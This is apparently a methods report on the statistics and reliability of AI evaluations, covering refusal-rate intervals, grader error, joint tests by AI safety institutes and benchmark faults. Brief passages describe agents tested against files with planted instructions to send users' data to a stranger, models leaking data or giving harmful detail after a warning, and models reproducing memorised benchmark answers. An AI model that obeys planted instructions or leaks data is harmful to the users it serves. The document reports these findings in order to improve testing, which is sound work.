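With nano-agent, a minimal scaffold, Devstral-2 looks twice as capable as DeepSWE-preview. With R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers used in its training, the two look almost equally capable. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to zero also reduced DeepSWE-preview's success rate with nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%.

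Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how far such effects undermine rankings. They define reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects the differences a tester wants to measure. For a ranking of models, a benchmark with *n*ₜ tasks and *n*ₛ scaffolds has reliability

*R* = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/*n*ₜ + σ²(model × scaffold)/*n*ₛ + σ²(rest)/(*n*ₜ*n*ₛ)].

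Each σ² is a variance. The model × scaffold term, for example, measures how much better some models do with particular scaffolds than the models' and scaffolds' averages would predict. Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by *n*ₜ but does not change the scaffold term.

Across nine agent benchmarks, rankings of fixed model-and-scaffold pairs had a reliability of 0.94–0.99, while rankings of the models themselves had a reliability of only 0.15–0.84. Hardy and colleagues project that infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web agents, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

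The exact values are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but the practical advice is still sound. A laboratory testing one product should use that product's scaffold. A laboratory making a claim about the underlying model should try several scaffolds before adding more tasks.

### Agents have become more capable faster than more reliable

The Princeton researchers who asked NIST to require repeated runs published their evidence in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier check had found to be sound.

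Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also tried five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. They then calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Their measure of **outcome consistency** averages (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeeded. With five attempts per task, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The measure is meant to be separate from capability, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. With only five attempts, the measure slightly overstates consistency. An agent with an even chance of success on every attempt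 would average 0.2, although its score would approach zero with many more attempts.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when prompts were paraphrased, so laboratories have good reason to vary their wording. Newer models were better calibrated: their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, they were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures.

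These findings come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each. The overall score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, though others could weight them differently. Readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint by Rabanser and colleagues calculated outcome consistency, so anyone who quotes their figures should record which version they come from.

### Two kinds of accuracy in NIST AI 800-3

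A laboratory has to decide what a score measures before it calculates the uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities. **Benchmark accuracy** is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, while **generalised accuracy** is performance on the wider population of similar questions that could have been included.

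If the laboratory only wants to measure performance on these 200 requests, their difficulty is fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from variation between trials. If the requests are a sample of thousands of similar ones, the interval has to be wider because the laboratory might have drawn an easier or harder set. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy.

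Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalised accuracy with a **generalised linear mixed model** (GLMM), a statistical technique common in other fields. In a simple version, the probability *p* that model *m* answers question *i* correctly follows

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a*ₘ + *b*ᵢ,

where *a*ₘ is the model's ability and *b*ᵢ is how easy the question is. The left side converts a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value. The GLMM treats the values of *b*ᵢ as random draws from a bell curve and estimates how wide the curve is. The analyst can then work out how much the score would vary with a different draw of questions.

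Keller and colleagues applied the technique to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from ordinary averaging, usually with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and a GLMM that describes the questions badly can give a narrow interval that is wrong. The method provides some ways to check these assumptions.

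The analysis also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about tables and one on logical fallacies. The models answered individual table questions more consistently, but their scores varied more from one table question to another, which the averages don't show. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models, so a laboratory should be wary of relying on experts to judge whether two sets of tasks are equally hard.

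None of the three benchmarks tests safety, but the technique can also be applied to safety tests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used GLMMs with a separate term for each prompt to analyse repeated runs of benchmarks that included SafetyBench. The wider population of prompts is harder to define for safety tests, because science questions can be drawn from a syllabus but nobody has a list of all the harmful requests that people might send to a bank.

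### The uncertainty of a refusal test

Suppose the laboratory again runs 200 requests five times each, this time on another version of the bank's chatbot. The grader marks 900 of the 1,000 responses "refused", a rate of 90%. Treating the responses as independent gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points.

That interval is too narrow for a claim about similar requests, because five responses to one request tend to agree. The **within-task correlation**, ρ, measures how strongly. It is 0 if responses to the same request are no more alike than responses to different requests, and 1 if all five always agree. With *k* trials of each task, the variance grows by a factor called the **design effect**:

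design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ.

For five trials and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The 1,000 responses then contain as much information as 294 independent ones, and the interval widens by a factor of √3.4, to about ±3.4 points.

| Within-task correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |
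| 0.3 | 2.2 | 455 | ±2.8 points |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 294 | ±3.4 points |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 217 | ±4.0 points |
| 1 | 5.0 | 200 | ±4.2 points |

The assumed correlation of 0.6 is plausible. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with R2E-Gym. If the correlation had been zero, the standard deviation of its score between runs of 500 tasks would have been 2.1 points. The observed standard deviation was 1.5 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. The same calculation for Devstral-2 with nano-agent gives about 0.7. Refusals may be more strongly correlated. In the earlier run, where 11 requests got through every time and four got through once, the correlation was about 0.93. A laboratory should estimate the correlation from its own trials.

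With a correlation of 0.6 between trials of the same request, quadrupling the trials per request from five to 20 would narrow the interval only from ±3.4 to ±3.3 points. Sending 1,000 different requests once each would narrow it to ±1.9 points with the original total number of trials, provided the laboratory could write 800 more good requests.

If the bank cares only about these 200 requests, the differences between them no longer count as uncertainty. That leaves 1 − ρ, or 0.4, of the variance, and the interval is about ±1.2 points. The simple calculation gives ±1.9, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and too narrow for generalised accuracy.

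### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The 90% is still only the share that the grader marked "refused". Suppose that human checks show the grader passes 5% of unsafe responses, marking them "refused" when they gave help, and fails 2% of safe ones. If the true refusal rate is θ, the observed rate should be

0.90 = 0.98θ + 0.05(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives (0.90 − 0.05)/(0.98 − 0.05), or about 91.4%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language-model graders.

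The corrected rate is higher than the observed one, even though the grader misjudges a larger share of unsafe responses than of safe ones, because far more responses are safe. Of 1,000 responses, about 914 are safe and 86 are unsafe. The grader wrongly fails about 18 of the safe ones and wrongly passes about four of the unsafe ones, so it marks 900 as "refused".

The correction also widens the interval. Dividing by 0.93 turns ±3.4 points into ±3.7, and the grader's error rates are also estimates. If they came from 100 safe and 100 unsafe responses with human labels, the interval would grow to roughly ±4.6. Nearly all of that increase comes from uncertainty about the 2% error rate, because it applies to so many responses. With 400 labelled safe responses instead of 100, the interval would shrink to about ±3.9. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a procedure for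 splitting the human labels between safe and unsafe responses to get the narrowest interval.

The correction can give impossible results when there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to recommendation systems that sometimes invent products. For one catalogue, people had labelled only three invented items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction is also unreliable when the grader is weak, because its denominator approaches zero as the grader approaches random guessing.

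A laboratory can reuse one set of human labels for several systems only if the grader makes the same errors on each, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. Larsen's results suggest that the errors can differ. Haiku graded two identical responses differently 0.44% of the time when they came from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of the time when they came from Qwen 2.5 7B. A laboratory should therefore check at least some labels for every new system.

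### Quality controls

A laboratory can estimate its own within-task correlation by running repeat trials. Published figures are a poor substitute because they may not apply to the laboratory's own tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the 2.2 to 6.0 points found on SWE-bench Verified apply only to that kind of task, model and set-up. The laboratory should also keep the result of every trial, since it cannot calculate the correlation from an average.

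In **control runs**, a laboratory regularly retests a fixed reference model. It needs limits on the results to distinguish a change in its equipment from chance variation. With the figures above, five trials of the same 200 requests have a standard error of 0.6 points. If the reference model usually scores 90%, limits at three standard errors are 88.2% and 91.8%. With weekly runs, chance alone would put a result outside these limits about once in seven years. Limits at two standard errors would catch smaller changes but cause two or three false alarms a year.

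These limits assume that only chance varies between runs. A laboratory whose batch sizes or hardware change from week to week should base its limits on the spread it sees in its first 20 or so control runs. If it serves the reference model with the deterministic software described above, it can use a stricter check, because any change in the text of a response means the set-up has changed. It should also regrade a stored set of responses with each control run, because any change in those labels comes from the grader.

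Grader checks compare the grader's labels with labels from people who have not seen the grader's. The study of recommendation systems acknowledges that its labelling form showed the grader's verdict, which would have nudged people towards agreeing with it.

A **power calculation** shows beforehand whether a test is large enough to detect a difference that matters. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites one by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs. Halving the difference to one point quadruples the number of runs to about 36.

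Suppose the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting an update that lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 87%, using the usual 5% significance level and a correlation of 0.6. Four trials of each request before and after the update are enough to test whether the rate fell on the same 200 requests. If the laboratory wants to generalise beyond those requests and draws a fresh set for each version, it needs about 1,200 requests per version with five trials each. Reusing the same requests for both versions would reduce that number, because much of the variation in difficulty between requests would cancel out. A laboratory that does this calculation only after the test may find that the test was likely to show "no significant change" whether or not the update lowered the refusal rate.

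### A precise answer to the wrong question

An interval covers only the sources of variation that the laboratory included. The ±4.6 points above cover the choice of requests, the randomness of the responses and the grader's measured errors. They don't cover the prompt wording, the scaffold or the provider, and they were calculated as if the people who labelled the responses made no mistakes.

A test can also have a narrow interval and still measure the wrong thing. With 100,000 independent requests, the grader that counts apologies would produce a score precise to within about 0.2 points, but the score would provide no more information about harmful help. More trials of the faulty airline tasks would only have made an undeserved low score look more certain.

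Human labels and log analysis can expose such faults, but they can't show whether the 200 requests resemble those the bank's customers will send. To find out, the bank would have to compare the requests with real conversations, including those in which the chatbot gave harmful help and nobody complained.

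## What happens when several laboratories run the same test

Repeating a test at a second laboratory can reveal errors that affect every run at the first. Such comparisons are routine in fields where laboratories are accredited. Government AI institutes have published at least four since 2024, and the gaps between laboratories' scores range from less than two percentage points to more than thirty.

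### How accredited fields score laboratories

ISOBudgets' *Proficiency Testing and Interlaboratory Comparisons*, a guide for calibration laboratories, describes a proficiency test as a formal exercise with a coordinating body, a reference laboratory and a score for each participant. The standard for organisers is ISO/IEC 17043, and ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2023) is the final draft of its current edition. A companion standard, ISO 13528, covers the statistics.

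Chemical Proficiency Testing's *Statistical Manual* (2019) shows how an Australian government scheme applies these statistics. To compare laboratories that measure lead in water, for example, the organiser fills many bottles from one batch and tests some to check that they are sufficiently alike. It sets an **assigned value**, the best available estimate of the true concentration. This estimate may come from the measured amount of lead the organiser added, from a reference laboratory, or from an average of the participants' results that outliers barely affect. The participants test their bottles without knowing the assigned value.

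The simplest score is the **z-score**:

*z* = (*x* − *X*)/σ,

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the assigned value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond −3 or 3 calls for action. If the assigned refusal rate for a chatbot were 90% and σ were 2 points, a laboratory that reported 84% would have a z-score of −3.

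The **En number** also takes account of the uncertainty that each side claims:

*E*ₙ = (*x* − *X*)/√(*U*ₓ² + *U*_X²).

The two *U* terms are expanded uncertainties, which correspond to a confidence interval of about 95%, according to Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry. A value below −1 or above 1 means the difference is larger than the stated uncertainties can explain.

Suppose one laboratory reports a refusal rate of 90 ± 3.4% for the bank's chatbot and another reports 84 ± 4.0%. There is no assigned value, so the second result takes its place:

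*E*ₙ = (90 − 84)/√(3.4² + 4.0²) = 6/5.25 ≈ 1.14.

The laboratories' results differ by more than their uncertainties allow. A reader who looked only at the intervals could miss this, because they overlap between 86.6% and 88%. The En number cannot show which laboratory is wrong, or whether the problem is a wrong score or an understated uncertainty.

The calculation also depends on what the ± means. If both figures were standard errors, the expanded uncertainties would be twice as large and En would fall to 0.57. The formula assumes that the two laboratories' errors are independent. If they sent the same 200 requests, an unusually easy set would raise both scores, so the choice of requests could not explain the gap. Without that part of the uncertainty, the intervals shrink to about ±1.2 and ±1.4 points, and En rises above 3.

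A laboratory can improve its En number by claiming a large uncertainty. If the second laboratory had reported 84 ± 8%, En would have been 0.69. The z-score would still be −3, which is a good reason to calculate both.

### The 2024 pilot found a fault in one institute's score

The US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024, before their international network first met. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how they tested Llama-3.1 405B, a downloadable model, on public benchmarks. All three ran GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The US institute also ran MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The teams used two test harnesses, Moonshot and Inspect, documented their settings and met every week.

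On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples, but Singapore got 89.9%, compared with 96.4 ± 0.5% for the US and 94.8 ± 0.6% for the UK. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to token limits and to how their code extracted answers from the model's output. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

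The institutes did not say what the ± figures represent. The figures are probably standard errors, because the simple formula gives standard errors of 0.6 and 0.5 points for the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set. If so, En for the remaining gap between the UK and the US is about 1.0, which is at the limit. The UK apparently used different worked examples, which may explain some of the gap.

The differences on SQuAD2.0 were deliberate, because the institutes wanted to see how prompts affected the score. F1 here measures how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.

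| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The US institute had also spent more time improving its prompts. Its score was 9.4 points above the UK's, with an En of more than 9 even if the ± figures are standard errors. The UK institute had tested the model with little help and the US institute had tested it after more elicitation, so their scores measured different things and neither institute had made a mistake. The network members suggested reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies.

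The pilot's strongest evidence is the fault it found in the Singapore result. The agreement afterwards is weaker evidence, because the teams had debugged their code together while they could see all the scores. If all three had set the same low token limit, there would have been no discrepancy to investigate. For later exercises, the teams discussed preregistration and agreeing on how to report negative results.

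### The multilingual exercise compared people with an automated grader

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which the network first described in February 2025. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes tested whether two models responded safely in ten languages, using a set of 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). Some languages had only part of the set.

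Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on Moonshot and used one language model to grade the responses. Staff at the participating institutes then labelled the responses in the languages they knew. Japan reran the Japanese tests and Australia reran the Mandarin ones, with the same settings but slightly different hardware or software for running the models. The main figures come from a single run per language, although Singapore had checked a few repeat runs in English and Japanese and found them consistent enough.

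The exercise therefore provides more evidence about graders than about laboratories. The automated grader disagreed with the human labels on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. Japanese had the highest rate, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. The rates for Korean, French and Farsi were between 6.7% and 8.9%.

Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful information anyway. In one example, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The grader accepted the response because of the warning, while the human annotator rejected it because the details seemed to encourage the test.

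Where the human and automated labels disagreed, the human label counted. But most languages had few annotators, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. Annotators could also apply different laws. The Canadian institute translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the responses in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt involved copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request no longer tested a copyright violation. Anyone setting an assigned value for a refusal test would therefore have to specify which jurisdiction's law applies.

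Outsiders would have trouble repeating the exercise. Vij and colleagues identify the models as Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), but do not say which results came from which model. They also say both models have 20–30 billion parameters, but the downloadable Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion, so a reader cannot be sure which Mistral model the institutes tested.

### The agent exercise varied one setting at a time

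The same nine participants published a third exercise, on agents, in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the full report. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on hacking.

In the tests for fraud and leaks, two agents used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but had a hidden trap, such as a file with instructions to send the user's data to a stranger. Singapore ran the main tests with one simple scaffold. According to the human labels, Model A behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and Model B in 23%.

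Both people and two language models graded the logs. According to UK AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, one model disagreed with the human labels on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. Disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% depending on the language. For instance, when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people usually marked it as a failure, while some models passed it because the agent had not finished. Errors in opposite directions could partly cancel out in the average score, but the models were usually more lenient than people, except in Mandarin, where both were stricter.

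The disagreement was higher than in the multilingual exercise, but the tasks, models, graders and labelling procedure had all changed. After feedback from the earlier exercise, Singapore kept the graders' verdicts off the main labelling sheet so that they would not influence the annotators. Some of the increase may reflect annotators labelling more independently.

France and South Korea tested some of the choices behind these scores. France wrote a new grading prompt that no longer asked the grader to work out what kind of risk a task posed, because the testers already knew this. South Korea ran Model A five times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no significant change in its safety.

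In the hacking part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models, E and F, on the 40 tasks in Cybench and the 79 in Intercode. They began with shared baseline settings: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the same tools. Each institute then varied different settings while holding the others fixed. This design is better suited to measuring the effect of the settings than differences between institutes, because the institutes divided the work instead of all repeating it.

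The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. With the baseline prompt and a temperature of 1.0, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode attempts and 10.5% of Cybench attempts. Changing the agent's prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect in the joint statistical analysis, and doubling the token limit added almost no successes. Prompting had made a large difference on SQuAD2.0 in the pilot, so a laboratory can't assume that a setting with little effect on one test will also have little effect on another.

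Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's barely changed. Seah and colleagues suggest this is because Model F had further settings that restricted it to the more likely tokens and Model E did not. The two models' outputs were therefore not equally random at the same temperature. The UK summary attributes the decline to Model F, but the full report's data point to Model E, so the summary probably swapped the labels.

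The logs also contained evidence of faults in the shared tasks and test environment, which a comparison between institutes could easily miss. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. One Intercode prompt referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. On another task, both agents failed all ten times, and at least one could not download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser.

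### Korea and Singapore ran the same scenarios separately

The clearest comparison of two laboratories came in January 2026. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes 11 scenarios in which agents had to do ordinary office or customer-service work, such as processing a refund, without leaking data. Singapore's institute and another country's each ran every scenario in their own environments, ten times with each of three models, for a total of 660 runs. Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no conditions for correctness and safety, which both institutes graded with a language model.

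| Result (Singapore / Korea) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that met every safety condition | 56.9% / 34.5% | 35.5% / 13.5% | 14.4% / 2.9% |
| Runs that were fully safe and fully correct | 39.4% / 8.2% | 13.6% / 2.9% | 2.1% / 0% |
| Individual safety conditions met | 84.1% / 79.4% | 69.5% / 59.5% | 63.5% / 59.6% |
| Safety conditions that never applied | 4.5% / 16.4% | 12.1% / 18.3% | 26.0% / 82.0% |

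Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but their scores differed widely. For Model A, the share of runs that were fully safe and fully correct differed by 31 points, which gives an En of about 3 if the runs are treated as independent. The institutes attribute the differences to their set-ups and scaffolds. For example, they implemented conversations with the simulated user differently, which may have affected how quickly an agent reached the turn limit.

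All-or-nothing scores magnify such differences. Suppose a task has ten independent conditions. An agent that meets each condition 97% of the time will meet all ten in 74% of runs, while an agent that meets each 90% of the time will do so in 35%. The results for Model A show a similar pattern, with the institutes five points apart on individual safety conditions but 22 points apart on fully safe runs.

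Using Model B as a reference would correct for the difference between the institutes on only one of the two measures. Subtracting its share of fully safe runs from Model A's would leave about 21 points at both institutes, so their bias would cancel almost perfectly. For runs that were both safe and correct, the same subtraction would leave 26 points in Singapore and only 5 in Korea, so the bias would not cancel.

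Model C's safety scores in Korea and Singapore look closer than they are. The institutes excluded safety conditions that depended on a step the agent had not taken, because an agent that never sends an email, for example, cannot leak anything in it. This removed 82% of Model C's safety conditions in Korea, and its 59.6% safety score there covers only 47 conditions, compared with 293 in Singapore. The institutes also excluded runs that hit the turn limit, which removed 41 of Model C's 110 runs in Korea and 13 in Singapore.

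Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs. They disagreed with the automated grader on 18% of the safety judgements at each institute, and on 6% of the correctness judgements in Singapore and 7% in Korea. The grader repeatedly counted an agent's access to sensitive data as a leak, even when the agent did not send the data anywhere. Both institutes used the same grading model, so their matching error rates on safety do not show that other graders would have a similar rate.

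The institutes did not establish which part of the set-up caused the gap. They could find out by swapping parts, for instance by running each scaffold in both environments. If the scores changed with the scaffold but not with the environment, the scaffold would be the likely cause.

### How close these exercises came to proficiency tests

| Exercise | Assigned value | Blind samples | Independent runs of the same tasks | Laboratories scored |
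|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | No | No; public benchmarks and shared results | Three institutes on two benchmarks, before joint debugging | No |
| Multilingual, 2025 | No; human labels served as a reference for the grader | No | Reruns in two languages | No |
| Agents, 2025 | No; human labels again served as a reference | No | Shared hacking baselines, after which institutes divided the work | No |
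| Korea and Singapore, 2026 | No | No; the institutes designed the tasks together | Two institutes on all 11 scenarios | No |

All four comparisons were meant to improve test methods, as their organisers said, and none was a proficiency test. It is sensible to improve the methods first, because an organiser cannot fairly mark a laboratory down for departing from a method that nobody has settled. But a customer could not use the results to decide whether a particular institute is competent.

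A proficiency test for AI would be easier to organise than one for water in one respect, because copies of a downloadable model don't vary as bottles of water can. Participants can confirm that their copies are identical by comparing fingerprints. The organiser could send every laboratory the same model, protocol and undisclosed tasks, and forbid them to discuss their results until everyone had reported. A reference laboratory could set the assigned value by running the protocol many times, though the value would hold only for that protocol.

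Testing the graders alone would be simpler still. The organiser could send every laboratory the same 500 stored responses and compare each laboratory's labels with those agreed by an expert panel. This would separate grading errors from differences in how laboratories run the model. The panel would have to state its rules for disclaimers and partial help, since people disagreed about these in the multilingual exercise.

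Without a reference laboratory, the organiser would have to judge each laboratory against the group's results, and the group may be small. ISO 13528 has a separate part on schemes with few participants. In the pilot, the median of the three initial GSM8K scores was 94.8%, so Singapore's 89.9% correctly appeared as the outlier. If two institutes had made the same mistake, the correct result would have appeared as the outlier. Laboratories may also take unusual care when they know they will be scored, so a good result may not reflect their everyday work.

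### One laboratory can run every test

Another way to make scores comparable is to have a single laboratory test all the models. NIST does this in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers have not seen. According to NIST (2026), outside organisations supply datasets and tasks, others supply models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. It publishes the results by model name, with a measure of uncertainty. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

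The programme began in the summer of 2026 with three tests, none of which measures dangerous capabilities. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on images from quantum devices, 10,000 on images of genetic variants and 3,000 on video frames that may show a public emergency. By mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one example model. Its average error rate on the genetics test was 0.56 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.57). If this is the plain average of the two kinds of error, as the name suggests, random guessing would score 0.5.

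Safety tests can also use hidden data. CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models on DualChem and that the questions are withheld from developers.

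When one laboratory tests every model, it uses the same harness, settings and grader for all of them, so a difference between two models' scores cannot come from one institute cutting off long answers and another not. The tasks are also less likely to leak if they stay in one laboratory than if they are sent to ten. Using one laboratory also costs less, because testing 30 models takes 30 test campaigns instead of the 150 needed with five laboratories.

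The main drawback of using a single laboratory is that nobody can see its bias. If only Korea had run the 11 scenarios, readers would have learned that Model A finished about 8% of runs safely and correctly, but not that another reasonable set-up would give 39%. The ranking of models would have been the same in that case, but a harness that suits some models better than others can change it. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test without the hidden data, and developers must trust the host with their models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in such benchmarks. This technology might reduce the need to trust a host with secrets, but it would not correct a faulty grader.

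A host could limit the problem by having other laboratories repeat a small part of its work. If four of them each retested three of the 30 models, the total would rise from 30 campaigns to 42. The three should include a strong model, a weak one and one with an unusual answer style, because the host's bias may differ between them. The other laboratories should write their own harness and choose their own grader, since installing the host's software would mostly confirm that it runs the same way elsewhere.

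## Test failures and corrections in published cases

In 2026, METR, OpenAI, Anthropic and Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, each published an account of a fault in tests they ran or relied on. A laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 would have to treat such faults as nonconforming work and assess their effect on earlier results. These organisations had no such duty, so the cases show how testers handle errors they choose to disclose.

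### METR's time-horizon correction

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on about 230 tasks. METR (2026) gives the formula in a post on how its modelling choices affect the estimates. The probability that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), with *x* = β(log *h* − log *t*),

where *h* is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time (the 50% time horizon) and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

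METR meant to choose the *h* and β that best fitted the results. Its code instead maximised 10 times a measure of fit, minus β², and this penalty on steep slopes made every curve too shallow. Statisticians often add such penalties on purpose (regularisation), but METR considers this one a mistake. On March 3, 2026, it replaced the 10 with 100,000, which made the penalty negligible.

The mistake inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models most. Most tasks are shorter than these models' horizons, so the results mainly determine the upper part of the curve, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For example, if a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 9.3 hours with a slope of 1 and 11.5 hours with a slope of 0.8. Correcting the slope from 0.8 to 1 would cut the estimate by 19%. METR's correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and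 changed those of earlier models less. It generally raised the 80% horizons, which the penalty had made too short.

METR does not explain who noticed the mistake or how. Because it had kept the result of every attempt, it could recalculate the horizons without testing any model again. METR could have caught the fault earlier by running the analysis code on simulated results for a model with a nine-hour horizon, because the code would have returned a longer horizon.

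The correction is small compared with the other uncertainties in the estimates. METR's corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, but it falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's results improved but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to allow for failures on easy tasks. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, so the corrected figure is imprecise.

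### Faulty tasks in two coding benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark. Experts reviewed 1,699 software repair tasks, with three experts on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that the review missed many faults.

OpenAI began the audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for slowing progress on the benchmark, where the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests required details that the instructions did not specify, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the instructions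 did not mention. If no honest solution could pass any of the 82, the highest honest score on the benchmark would be 83.6%, which would explain much of the slowdown.

The engineers reviewed only tasks that a strong model tended to fail, so they were looking for faults that made scores too low. OpenAI separately looked for memorised answers, which make scores too high. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. The two faults push scores in opposite directions, so nobody can correct an old score by adding or subtracting a few points. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

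OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one several times, and a researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their count 249 (34.1%) were broken. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

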